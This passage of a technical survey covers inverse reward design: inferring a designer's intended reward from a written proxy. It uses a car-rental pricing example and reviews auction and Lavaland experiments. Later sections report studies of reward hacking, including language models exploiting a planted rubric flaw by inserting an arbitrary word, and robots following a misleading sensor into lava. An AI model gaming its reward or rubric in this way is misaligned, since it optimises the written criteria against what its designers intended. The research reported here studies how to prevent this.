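Even a perfect record of what agents do and a correct model of how they choose can leave the reward uncertain. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) points out that a payoff of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because an agent who gains nothing from any action has no reason to change.

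The noisily rational model rules out that explanation whenever the agent favours some actions over others, but it leaves two kinds of ambiguity. One is called potential shaping. It attaches an arbitrary number Φ (phi) to each state and changes the reward to

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where γ is the discount factor. In effect, the agent gets a bonus for entering a state and repays it, adjusted for the delay, on leaving. Over time the bonuses and repayments cancel, so the agent behaves as before.

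The other ambiguity comes from chance. If an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, a reward of 10 either way has the same average as 20 for heads and nothing for tails. An agent that maximises its average reward will behave the same way with either reward.

Skalse and Abate show that neither ambiguity affects the ranking of policies, so an observer with the right model of choice will rank them correctly. But the ranking holds only for the environment the observer has modelled. If the coin later lands heads nine times in ten, the second reward averages 18 and the first still averages 10. When a platform infers owners' rewards to design new rules, those rules may change the odds in this way.

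### When the model of choice is wrong

Skalse and Abate also ask what happens if the observer has the wrong model of how the agent chooses. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, about 0.7 if they have nothing in common, and 1 if they rank all policies in opposite orders.

By this measure, a wrong β is harmless because it stretches or shrinks the inferred reward without changing the ranking, but it can still matter to a platform. The owner who prefers a price of 65 to 55 by odds of 2.7 to 1 has a cost of 30 if β is 0.01. An observer who assumed a β of 0.02 would conclude that the profits differ by only 50 and infer a cost of 25. With either cost, 65 is more profitable than 55, but the best price differs once other prices are possible.

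A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Suppose the agent's true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. A bonus and repayment with a Φ of 10,000 for some state cancel out at the observer's discount factor, but at the agent's they leave a net gain of 100 per visit. Since Φ can be any size, the observer may infer a reward dominated by something the agent does not care about. Skalse and Abate prove that however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, and that the same holds for errors in the observer's model of how actions lead to results.

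Small errors in the observed behaviour can also produce large differences on their scale. An owner who chooses 65 in 501 of 1,000 weeks and one who chooses it in 499 have opposite preferences, but no one could tell them apart from a realistic record of their choices. Mistaking one for the other would do them very little harm because both are nearly indifferent, but the scale doesn't account for the strength of a preference.

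The result about discount factors is harder to dismiss, though it too describes the worst case. A badly wrong reward can fit the behaviour, but an algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards might never choose it. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate rewards could avoid the problem, provided the true reward stays among them. The car example limits them by assuming that the owner cares only about profit, so an error of 10 about demand can move the estimated cost by at most 10. If the owner also hates dealing with strangers, that assumption is wrong and the true reward is not among the candidates.

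### More hopeful results

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had earlier reached a more optimistic view. They too can construct a tiny bias that leads to an enormous error. But their construction makes the person biased at exactly the actions that happen to be in the record, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under stronger assumptions, they prove that

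average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the observer's model of it. The constant c is larger when actions identify the reward more precisely. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error by about 29 percent. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

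The proof assumes that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have several rewards that fit equally well. The proof also assumes that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this assumption fails. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because a reward of 0.001 for success is very close to a reward of −0.001 but leads to the opposite behaviour.

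Hong and colleagues prove that D grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result, because Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rules out the alternatives with a huge Φ. But the limit can be too loose to be very useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, D could be as high as 11 under their formula, even though a model that picked among the five actions at random would have a D of at most 1.6.

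Their experiments are better evidence. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers tried to infer the pad's location from this behaviour, using models that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation of real players. The more closely the model matched the players, the smaller the error in the inferred location, with no sudden failures. This was a fairly easy test, since the only unknown was one number and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct model of the players.

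A rough account of people's biases may be enough to infer what they want. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational gave very poor results. Allowing for short-sightedness often worked far better, even when the observer got its degree wrong. But the observer still has to learn about the bias. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot recover both preferences and biases from one set of behaviour just by favouring the simplest joint explanation. For example, habit and a cost of 30 both fit the record of the owner who always charges 65.

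### Inferring what a click is worth

Advertising auctions are a good place to try these methods, because the platform sees every bid but not what a click is worth to the bidder. Search engines have commonly used the generalised second-price auction, in which higher bidders get better positions and each pays roughly the next bid below their own. Bidders can often gain by bidding less than a click is worth to them, so the platform cannot assume that a bid equals the click's value to the bidder.

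Economists usually infer bidders' values from their bids by assuming that every bidder is already making the best response to the others. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) argue that this assumption is unrealistic where advertisers and prices change constantly. They assume only that bidders learn well enough to have low regret. A bidder's regret is the extra profit it would have made by always using the single bid that was best in hindsight.

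Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $100. A higher bid would have brought 150 clicks for $200, and a lower one 60 clicks for $40. If the advertiser has no regret, the 50 extra clicks cannot be worth more than the extra $100, so a click is worth at most $2. The 40 clicks it would have lost by bidding less must be worth at least the $60 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least $1.50. If the advertiser's regret could be as high as $10 a day, a click could be worth between $1.25 and $2.20.

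This is nearly the condition that defined Zhao and colleagues' approximate equilibria. Nekipelov and colleagues use it to search over values given the behaviour, rather than over behaviour given the rewards.

They applied the method to a week of bids from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They estimated that advertisers typically bid about 60 percent of what a click was worth to them. For around 30 percent of the listings in an account, the bids fitted with almost no regret, and advertisers seemed to be still learning on the rest. The estimates could not be checked because nobody knew the advertisers' real values. To get a single number, the researchers chose the value that made regret smallest as a share of the possible profit. Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos acknowledge in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) that this choice favours larger values, which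 would make advertisers seem to bid a smaller share of their value than they do.

### A test with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) could check the estimates because they had assigned the values themselves. They put 120 people into groups of five, and each group competed in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the player. Half the groups used the second-price format, and the other half used one in which bidding one's true value is always best.

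Players changed their bids more often as the session went on, even when the best strategy was to bid the value they had been given. Although this suggests they were not in equilibrium, estimates that assumed equilibrium were only slightly less accurate than estimates that assumed low regret. The table shows the typical error in the estimated values, as a percentage of the true values.

| Auction | Low regret | Methods that assume equilibrium |
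|---|---|---|
| Truthful bidding is best | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Generalised second-price | 25.5% | 28.9% and 30.6% |

Only the difference between 25.5 and 30.6 percent was statistically significant. The low-regret method's main advantage is that it works for both auctions without modification.

In the truthful format, the errors were about 13 percent for players with the highest value and about 40 percent for those with the lowest. Players with low values kept bidding too much, apparently out of frustration at losing, and gave up more than half the profit they could have made, while the highest-value players gave up less than 6 percent. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so the difference came from the players' position in the auction rather than their character.

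In the second-price auctions, the low-regret method's estimates for bidders who usually came last averaged 137 percent of their true values. A platform that set a minimum price from such estimates could drive out its weakest bidders. Correcting for the bias reduced the error a good deal, but Nisan and Noti calculated the correction from the true values, which a real platform would not have. They also averaged over all possible values, giving more weight to those with lower regret. This improved the estimates using only data available to a platform.

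### Estate agents on Zillow

Jalaly and colleagues applied the method to auctions for advertising space that Zillow, an American property website, was trying out. The bidders were local estate agents, who placed their own bids but had a tool that recommended one. The researchers had data from 57 markets but inferred values in only six, where the agents changed their bids often enough.

Most of these estate agents had small budgets and spent them completely, which made it hard to infer how much they valued a view. An estate agent who already gets as many views as the budget can buy will behave the same way whether a view is worth 5 cents or 5 dollars, so low regret puts no upper limit on the value. More data of the same kind would not help, but data from a period with a larger budget might.

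For each estate agent, the researchers picked the value that made the agent's regret smallest, then checked whether following the recommended bid would have been better. Their percentages correspond to 72 estate agents, of whom 21 did better with their own bids than they would have with the recommended ones, 15 did worse and 36 did equally well. The 36 include those who followed the recommendation.

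Jalaly and colleagues conclude that Zillow should have used the recommended bid by default, and that estate agents ignored it because they did not trust it. But more estate agents gained from their own bids than lost, so the counts alone do not support these conclusions. The method favours the agents' own bids, because it picks the value at which those bids look best, so the tool may have been better than it appears. The data are not enough to tell without the agents' true values.

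### When several agents interact

When there are several agents, each one's behaviour also depends on what it expects the others to do. An owner may charge a low price because the car is cheap to run or because they expect a rival to cut prices. *MA-UITD* (2026), a paper on inferring rewards from social behaviour, notes that when agents' interests are not purely opposed, their behaviour does not determine their rewards without further assumptions. Methods such as the one in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) learn a separate reward for each agent, which adds to the number of unknowns.

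Goktas and colleagues treat the problem as a contest between two programs. One proposes payoffs for the agents, and the other looks for an agent who could gain under those payoffs by acting differently. If the second finds no such agent, the payoffs explain the behaviour.

They tested this on simulated markets in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods. Each test used 500 markets for which they knew the true answers. The table shows how often the method recovered those answers.

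| Buyers' preferences | Only budgets unknown | Budgets and valuations unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (goods replace each other at a fixed rate) | 100% | 12% |
| Cobb–Douglas (a fixed share of the budget goes to each good) | 100% | 99.6% |
| Leontief (goods are useful only in fixed proportions) | 36.8% | 1% |

The first two rows show that the form of buyers' preferences strongly affects how well their valuations can be inferred. A Cobb–Douglas buyer's spending shows directly how much they value each good. A linear buyer spends everything on whichever goods give the most value per dollar, so many different valuations lead to the same purchases. In the linear markets, the method usually found the wrong valuations, but these explained the observed behaviour nearly as well as the true ones, since buyers who held them could have gained almost nothing by acting differently.

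Goktas and colleagues then modelled the Spanish electricity market and predicted its hourly prices. Their model's mean squared error was half that of ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. According to the dates in the paper, the training data ran to the end of 2018 and the test data began in January 2018, so both methods were trained on part of the test period. Even without that overlap, the test would have shown only that the model predicts prices. The model assumes that consumers have linear preferences, and for such preferences the method recovered budgets and valuations together only 12 percent of the time.

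A researcher may also not know how rational the agents are. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers rewards and rationality together in competitive games. It proves that the answer is unique only if the behaviour is varied enough and the researcher fixes the scale of the rewards. The scale must be fixed because doubling every reward and halving the rationality parameter β would leave all choices the same.

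*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) constructs the set of all rewards, up to a size limit, that fit the observed play, rather than choosing one. The platform can do the same for the owner who charges 65. If it knows that the owner maximises profit and that the owner expects demand to be between 100 − p and 110 − p, it can conclude that the cost is between 20 and 30.

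## Treating the written reward as evidence: inverse reward design

The reward function a designer writes is evidence of what the designer wants, just as the price a car owner charges is evidence of the owner's costs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the name "inverse reward design" for the task of inferring the intended reward from the written one. Their system works out which true rewards could have led a competent designer to write that function, given the settings the designer had in mind. It does not treat the written function as the definition of its job.

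They compare this with how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. What an omission from a reward function implies also depends on context. An engineer who tested a robot only on lawns and dirt paths had no reason to mention lava. If the engineer had tested it beside a volcano, leaving lava out would suggest that lava didn't matter.

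The method depends on one assumption, that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment. The proxy may lead to bad behaviour anywhere else.

### The likelihood and the posterior

In the paper, a reward is a weighted sum of features of a robot's path, such as the number of steps on dirt and on grass. With weights of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, a path with six steps on dirt and two on grass scores 6 × (−1) + 2 × (−3) = −12.

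Let w be the weights of a possible true reward and v the weights of the proxy. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that a designer who wants w will write v is

P(v | w, M) = exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

M is the training environment, without a reward. φ(v) (phi) lists the average feature counts over the paths ξ (xi) that the designer expects a system with proxy v to take in M. The designer expects the system to be nearly optimal, so the probability of a path rises exponentially with its proxy reward. The dot product w · φ(v) multiplies each count by its matching weight and adds the results, which gives the true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces. β sets how reliably the designer picks a good proxy, as it did for an agent's choice of action in the noisily rational model.

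Z(w) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities of all possible proxies add up to 1:

Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · φ(v′))

The sum runs over every proxy v′ that the designer could have written, and becomes an integral if the weights can take any value. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate reward once the system has taken the proxy into account:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

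P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the system receives the proxy. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

These formulas depend on the proxy only through the behaviour it produces in M. If M contains no lava, the lava count is zero for every proxy, and any weight on lava is multiplied by zero. The proxy therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the system's beliefs about lava don't change.

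Leaving out Z(w) would favour candidates that score everything highly. "Revenue plus 1,000" ranks prices exactly as "revenue" does, but with β at 0.01 it would look about 22,000 times as likely. Dividing by Z(w) removes this advantage, because the extra 1,000 raises the score of every proxy's behaviour equally.

Z(w) is very hard to compute because the system has to work out what it would do under every proxy the designer might have written, which means solving a planning problem for each one. If each weight can take ten values, four weights give 10,000 problems and 20 weights give 10²⁰.

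Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The simpler one draws a limited number of proxies at random, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate w among the proxies helped. Their printed formula omits the exponential from the term for w, apparently by mistake.

Their other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths:

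Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The system works out how it would behave in M under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

### What "revenue" reveals about the designer

Suppose the car platform's designer tested the reward "revenue" only in a simulated market where owners had no costs. The system has two candidates for the true reward: revenue, and revenue minus owners' costs. When costs are zero, both give every price the same score.

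A designer with either aim would have been equally satisfied to see the system charge 50. The proxy is therefore equally likely under both candidates, and if the system began with even odds between them, the odds stay even. When it enters a market where each rental costs the owner 30, the best price is 50 under one candidate and 65 under the other. The system has no evidence for choosing between them, but it does record its uncertainty, whereas a system that took "revenue" literally would charge 50.

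The same proxy would be better evidence if the designer had tested it in settings where owners had costs. The table assumes that the designer could see those costs and had to choose between the two formulas, with even prior odds and β = 0.01.

| Owners' cost in the test market | Owners' profit at a price of 50 | Owners' profit at their best price | Odds that the designer meant revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
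| 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 to 1 |
| 6 | 2,200 | 2,209 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1,225 | 9.5 to 1 |

With a cost of 30, a designer who cared about owners' profit would have lost 225 of it by writing "revenue", and one who cared about revenue would have lost as much of that by writing the other formula. The odds are e^(0.01 × 225), or about 9.5. So a record of the tests can help an outsider tell whether the designer forgot the owners or chose to ignore them.

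But the calculation goes wrong if the designer could not see the costs. Real platforms test their systems in markets where owners have costs, and no database records most of those costs. A designer who settled on "revenue" in such a market had no more chance to notice the owners' losses than one who tested in a market without costs. A system that used the last row of the table would assign odds of 9.5 to 1 that the designer did not care about those losses. M therefore has to be the market as the designer saw it, which fits the paper's definition of M as the world where the designer believes the system will operate. But someone has to write down what the designer could and could not see.

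The odds also depend heavily on β. In the last row, they would be 90 to 1 if β were 0.02 and 1.25 to 1 if it were 0.001.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on Lavaland, a set of grid maps based on the story of Alice's robot. The true reward is for reaching a target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. Apart from the target, the training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps are 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava.

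The researchers compared a robot that took its proxy literally with robots that computed a posterior using one of the two approximations. The robots with a posterior planned cautiously, judging each step by the least favourable reward in a sample. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which a robot touched lava.

In the side-effect condition, the robot can recognise lava, but the proxy's weight on lava is arbitrary because the training map contains none. A robot that takes the proxy literally drives across lava if that is the shortest route. A robot with a posterior over the true reward finds that every weight on lava explains the proxy equally well, including very negative ones, so it goes round the lava.

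The reward-hacking condition gives the robot two sensors, each of which identifies dirt, grass and the target. The sensors always agree in training, but on the test maps one identifies lava as the target and the other identifies it as grass. If the proxy relies on the wrong sensor, a robot that takes the proxy literally goes to the lava. Relying on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot with a posterior does not rely on one alone and heads for the square that both identify as the target. In both conditions, the robots with a posterior touched lava less often than the literal robots.

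A harder version removes the lava indicator. The robot receives 50 numbers for each square, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer, who has forgotten that lava exists, wants to score the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. The designer can do this by fitting a linear formula to 1,000 examples of the known terrains, or by training a classifier to label each square as target, dirt or grass and scoring the labels.

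With the linear formula, the results were much like those in the simpler conditions. Every method did worse with the classifier. A literal robot was fairly likely to find at least one lava square that the classifier had labelled as the target. Inference was also harder, because the robot had to use a linear reward over the 50 numbers to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers.

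These experiments show that the posterior is uncertain where it should be. They are weaker evidence that it would help a real designer, since nobody wrote the proxies to solve a problem of their own, and in the two simpler conditions the researchers drew them at random. The measure also counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly. The researchers chose their planning rule after comparing several on the side-effect and reward-hacking features, which probably inflates the results.

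### One reward for each setting

Designers usually adjust a reward until it works in every test setting at once, and a change that fixes one setting often spoils another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each setting instead. The system treats every one of them as evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

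P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N)

This differs from averaging the formulas. Suppose the platform's designer writes "revenue" for a market without costs, and "revenue minus 30 per rental" for a market where each rental visibly costs the owner 30. Averaging the two formulas would subtract 15 per rental and set a price of 57.5. But the reward from the first market is no evidence either way, while the reward from the second favours owners' profit over revenue by 9.5 to 1. Ratner and colleagues planned with the average reward under the posterior, which here subtracts about 27 per rental and gives a price of 63.6.

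They tested the idea on people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. Thirty people designed rewards for navigating five grid maps, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both approaches, and writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average and was rated 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. In new environments, the resulting behaviour also had 69.8 percent less regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible behaviour.

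Some of this gain could have come from treating rewards as evidence rather than from writing a separate reward for each setting. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards that people had written for all the settings together. The inference improved those rewards, but the separate rewards still did better.

Three follow-up studies of 80 people each found smaller average reductions of 25.7 percent in time and 43.6 percent in regret. The approach worked best when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two, the trade-off was easy with either approach, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. The approach saved time with five maps, but not clearly with three, seven or nine.

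This is the best evidence that the idea helps people, but the participants had a much easier task than a platform's designer. They saw the path they were supposed to produce and only had to find weights that reproduced it. A designer must first decide what a good price is, and dividing the market into settings does not make an owner's hidden costs easier to see.

### Choosing what to ask the designer

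A finished proxy shows what the designer considers best in the training environment, but not how the designer ranks the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a program that buys flights for a customer, Alice. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward until it picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop. By then the reward covers price and stopovers but not overnight flights, which she forgot because the program never wrongly chose one. On the next trip it buys a cheap overnight flight that she dislikes.

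Their remedy is to ask Alice to choose from small sets of reward functions. One question offers two rewards that both ignore stopovers. The first would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is as good as the $7 non-stop, but Alice prefers the second, which shows that avoiding a night flight is worth the extra $2 to her. Asking about inferior options can reveal much more about her preferences. If Alice only picks the best of five options, there are five possible answers, but comparing the options in pairs can reveal her full ranking, out of 120 possible rankings.

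The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the true reward were known)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term favours questions whose answers the program can't predict. The second term counts against questions that Alice would answer more or less at random whatever she wanted.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on grid navigation and on a flight-shopping problem that had 100 flights with 20 features each. The system usually began with a million candidate rewards and asked 20 questions. Questions with many options were more informative at first, but after as few as five questions, small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than repeatedly letting the designer pick from every possible proxy. Choosing questions by information gain worked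 much better than choosing them at random, and often identified the true reward exactly.

The simulated designers made errors exactly as the method assumes, with the same β of 0.5. Real people may find two unfamiliar reward functions much harder to compare, so Mindermann and colleagues also designed questions in which the designer gives the weights of one or a few features while the rest are held fixed.

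Well-chosen questions don't help if the training environment lacks the relevant feature, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the platform asks its designer to choose between "revenue" and "revenue minus owners' costs". In a market without costs, both lead to a price of 50, so the designer chooses at random and the information gain is zero. In a market with costs of 6, using the earlier β of 0.01, the gain is only about 0.0015 bits. With costs of 30, it is 0.55 bits, more than half of what the system needs to determine which reward the designer intends.

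The system should therefore choose the setting as well as the question. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) developed a method that proposes new environments where the current reward is likely to fail and asks the designer to revise the reward for those environments. In a simplified driving task, with both simulated designers and robotics experts, the method found harder cases and improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. But it can only propose environments that its simulator can produce, so if the platform's simulator does not model costs, the method will never propose a market with costs.

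*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) uses batches of environments that the system meets after release. The system asks the designer to compare rewards in each one and carries its updated posterior into the next batch. In grid simulations, this let a robot learn about terrain that had not appeared before. A pricing platform could similarly go back to its designer when a new kind of owner joined. It would already have been setting that owner's prices by then, so it would also need the cautious planning that Liampas combined with the questions.

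*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use probabilities. People with no expertise compare outcomes, and each answer rules out the weights that conflict with it. The paper gives a limit on the number of comparisons needed to reach a chosen precision. Ruling out weights is easier to check than computing a posterior, but one mistaken answer could exclude the true weights.

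### Where the inference can fail

The posterior can assign probability only to the candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of the three colours expresses what the designer wants, in which case no amount of evidence would lead the robot to the true reward.

The system may give no warning of this. In one test, Mindermann and colleagues used a true reward that depended on combinations of features but let the system consider only simple weighted sums. Its posterior became narrow, yet its choices in new environments stayed poor. When they let it consider combinations, it could learn the more complicated reward from the same kind of simple question. The car platform would have this problem if its designer cared whether owners felt fairly treated but the list contained only revenue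 and profit.

The model also assumes that the designer's mistakes are independent, and the inference can fail if they are not. A designer who leaves out costs because no database records them will leave them out everywhere. Suppose this designer writes "revenue" for ten separate markets, each with hidden costs of 30, and the system wrongly assumes that the costs were visible. The system then treats one repeated oversight as ten independent pieces of evidence that the designer does not care about owners. Each market multiplies the odds of that conclusion by 9.5, and together they put the odds at about 6 billion to 1.

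Designers may also choose a reward for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour they want. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts commonly search by hand for a reward that also helps the algorithm learn faster. If a designer rejected a good reward because training on it was too slow, inverse reward design would wrongly infer that the designer disliked the behaviour that reward encourages.

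Combining several kinds of evidence helps only if the model of each is roughly right. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a written proxy as one kind of choice, alongside actions such as rewarding or punishing a robot, so that a system can use them all together. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) examines what happens when the sources disagree. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. Her options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9.

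Alice's words point to the $9 flight and her history to the $1 flight. Every candidate reward fits at least one of these badly, so multiplying the likelihoods can produce a meaningless posterior. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the system keep a wider range of rewards, including some under which a flight in between is best, and ask Alice before buying. Their method balanced caution and usefulness well in a toy environment. They acknowledge that a wider range also gives the system less guidance about what to do.

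The amount of computation needed is a further obstacle. Mindermann and colleagues reduced it by choosing 100 proxies in advance, working out the behaviour each would produce, and reusing the results for every question. This is quick on a small grid. In a simulation like the AI Economist, where the workers and the planner learn together, it could require 100 separate training runs before the first question is asked.

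Better inference also cannot supply information that the designer never gave. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that a message of k bits gives a system at most k bits of information about the true reward. Twenty answers with five options each provide at most about 46 bits. That is enough to pick one reward from a million, which takes about 20 bits, but far too little if a safe reward for a highly capable system needs millions of bits. The posterior can still show the system which questions remain open.

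### Prompts and rubrics as proxies

Recent work applies the same idea to language models, where the proxy is often text. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as the proxy reward and the user's unstated intention as the true one. The gap between them includes requirements the user took for granted and options the user had already rejected without writing down why.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) does the same for rubrics, the written criteria that developers use to grade a model's answers. It treats a rubric as one estimate of the criteria its writer might have intended, and suggests training a model against several plausible versions. A model that merely writes "I have ensured safety" might satisfy one version but would probably fail another. This is an untested research suggestion.

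Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, tested a method in which the model rewrites the rubric. The model answers under the original rubric, explains why its answer scores well, uses both the answer and the explanation to revise the rubric, and then answers again under the revised version. For a set of writing tasks, Gallego planted a flaw in each rubric: a line of code that promised top marks for including an arbitrary word. Across five models, the method reduced the share of answers containing the word from 59 percent to 3.2 percent. Telling the models not to exploit the rubric reduced it only to about 42 percent. In a smaller test on coding tasks, the share fell from 69 percent to zero.

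However, the planted flaws were conspicuous. A model can delete an odd instruction because it stands out from the rest of the rubric, but an omission provides no such clue. For example, "Maximise revenue" reads naturally without any mention of owners' costs. A language model might still infer those costs from its general knowledge of business, which would give it a better prior than a grid robot has about lava, but Gallego did not test such omissions. The method also produces only one revised rubric, with no measure of its uncertainty.

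Some methods with similar names try to find out what training taught a model to pursue, rather than what its designer intended. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's answers before and after reward training and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores ranked answers much as the originals did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. *The Alignment Auditor* infers a distribution over a model's possible objectives from its behaviour. If a pricing system had learned to maximise revenue, these methods might confirm it, but they would not show whether its designer had meant to include costs.

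None of these papers reports a pricing platform, tax authority or auction that uses inverse reward design. The flight-shopping simulation comes closest to an economic application, but it has one simulated customer and no sellers who respond. The method also infers only what the designer wants. Even certainty that a platform's designer cares about owners' profit would leave each owner's costs unknown.

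## Choosing an action when the reward is uncertain

After inverse reward design, the car platform's system can still assign equal probability to two rewards: revenue, p(100 − p), and owners' profit, (p − 30)(100 − p). Revenue is highest at a price of 50 and owners' profit at 65, so the one price the system charges depends on its rule for weighing the two possibilities.

### Four rules on one example

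The average of the two rewards is (p − 15)(100 − p). A system that maximises this average sets a price of 57.5, where 115 − 2p = 0.

The worst-case rule, which Zhao and colleagues applied to agents' responses, here means choosing the price at which the lower of the two scores is highest. Subtracting the owners' costs lowers the score at every price below 100, so the lower score is always the owners' profit, which is highest at a price of 65.

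The system can also apply the worst-case rule to changes from the outcome at 50, the price the designer tested. Moving to a price of p changes revenue by −(p − 50)², which is negative for every price except 50. Any move therefore lowers at least one of the possible rewards, so the system stays at 50.

The remaining rule, which decision theorists call minimax regret, picks the price that makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice under a given reward. Here it is (p − 50)² if the designer meant revenue and (p − 65)² if the designer meant profit. Between 50 and 65, lowering one regret raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at 57.5. Each regret is then 7.5², or 56.25.

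| Rule | Price | Revenue | Owners' profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 57.5 | 2,443.75 | 1,168.75 | 56.25 |
| Highest worst case | 65 | 2,275 | 1,225 | 225 |
| Highest worst-case change from a price of 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 225 |
| Minimax regret | 57.5 | 2,443.75 | 1,168.75 | 56.25 |

Averaging and minimax regret give the same price here only because the odds are even. If the odds were 9.5 to 1 that the designer meant revenue, averaging would give a price of about 51.4. Minimax regret would still give 57.5 because it ignores the probabilities, which is an advantage if they are unreliable but wastes information if they are good.

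### Averaging ignores the spread

The averaging system charges the same price as it would if it were certain that each rental costs 15, although neither candidate reward has a cost of 15. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in their appendix that, in general, maximising the average over a set of rewards is the same as planning with the mean reward. If the candidates had costs of 14 and 16 instead of 0 and 30, the price would still be 57.5, but the regret would be 0.25 instead of 56.25.

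The same thing happens in language model training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if training replaces each uncertain score with its average, it makes the same update as a system with no uncertainty.

If the probabilities are right and the rewards are on a common scale, no rule gives a higher expected true reward than choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average reward across the candidate reward functions. The main argument for caution is that the probabilities come from a model of the designer, and that model may be wrong. Averaging also gives a system no signal that it should stop and ask.

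### The choice of zero

Adding 1,000 to every revenue score would not change the price chosen by averaging. It could change the price chosen by a worst-case rule, which compares the score under one reward with the score under another. The worst-case price of 65 comes from scoring both rewards as zero when nobody rents a car. If both rewards are instead scored as zero at a price of 50, the worst-case price is 50.

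If the designer had tested a price of 60, the system would have stayed at 60, because a higher price lowers revenue and a lower one reduces owners' profit. The same is true of any tested price from 50 to 65. When rewards are measured this way, the worst-case rule keeps whatever the designer tested unless every candidate reward favours a change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a planner that chooses between two actions by their worst-case reward. If the second action scores zero under every candidate reward, the planner will choose it unless the first is better under every candidate. Since the zero point is usually arbitrary, they conclude that a cautious planner needs a deliberately chosen reference point. They tried three on their Lavaland maps: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward each map offered overall. Average training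 behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. They expect the right reference point to vary from case to case.

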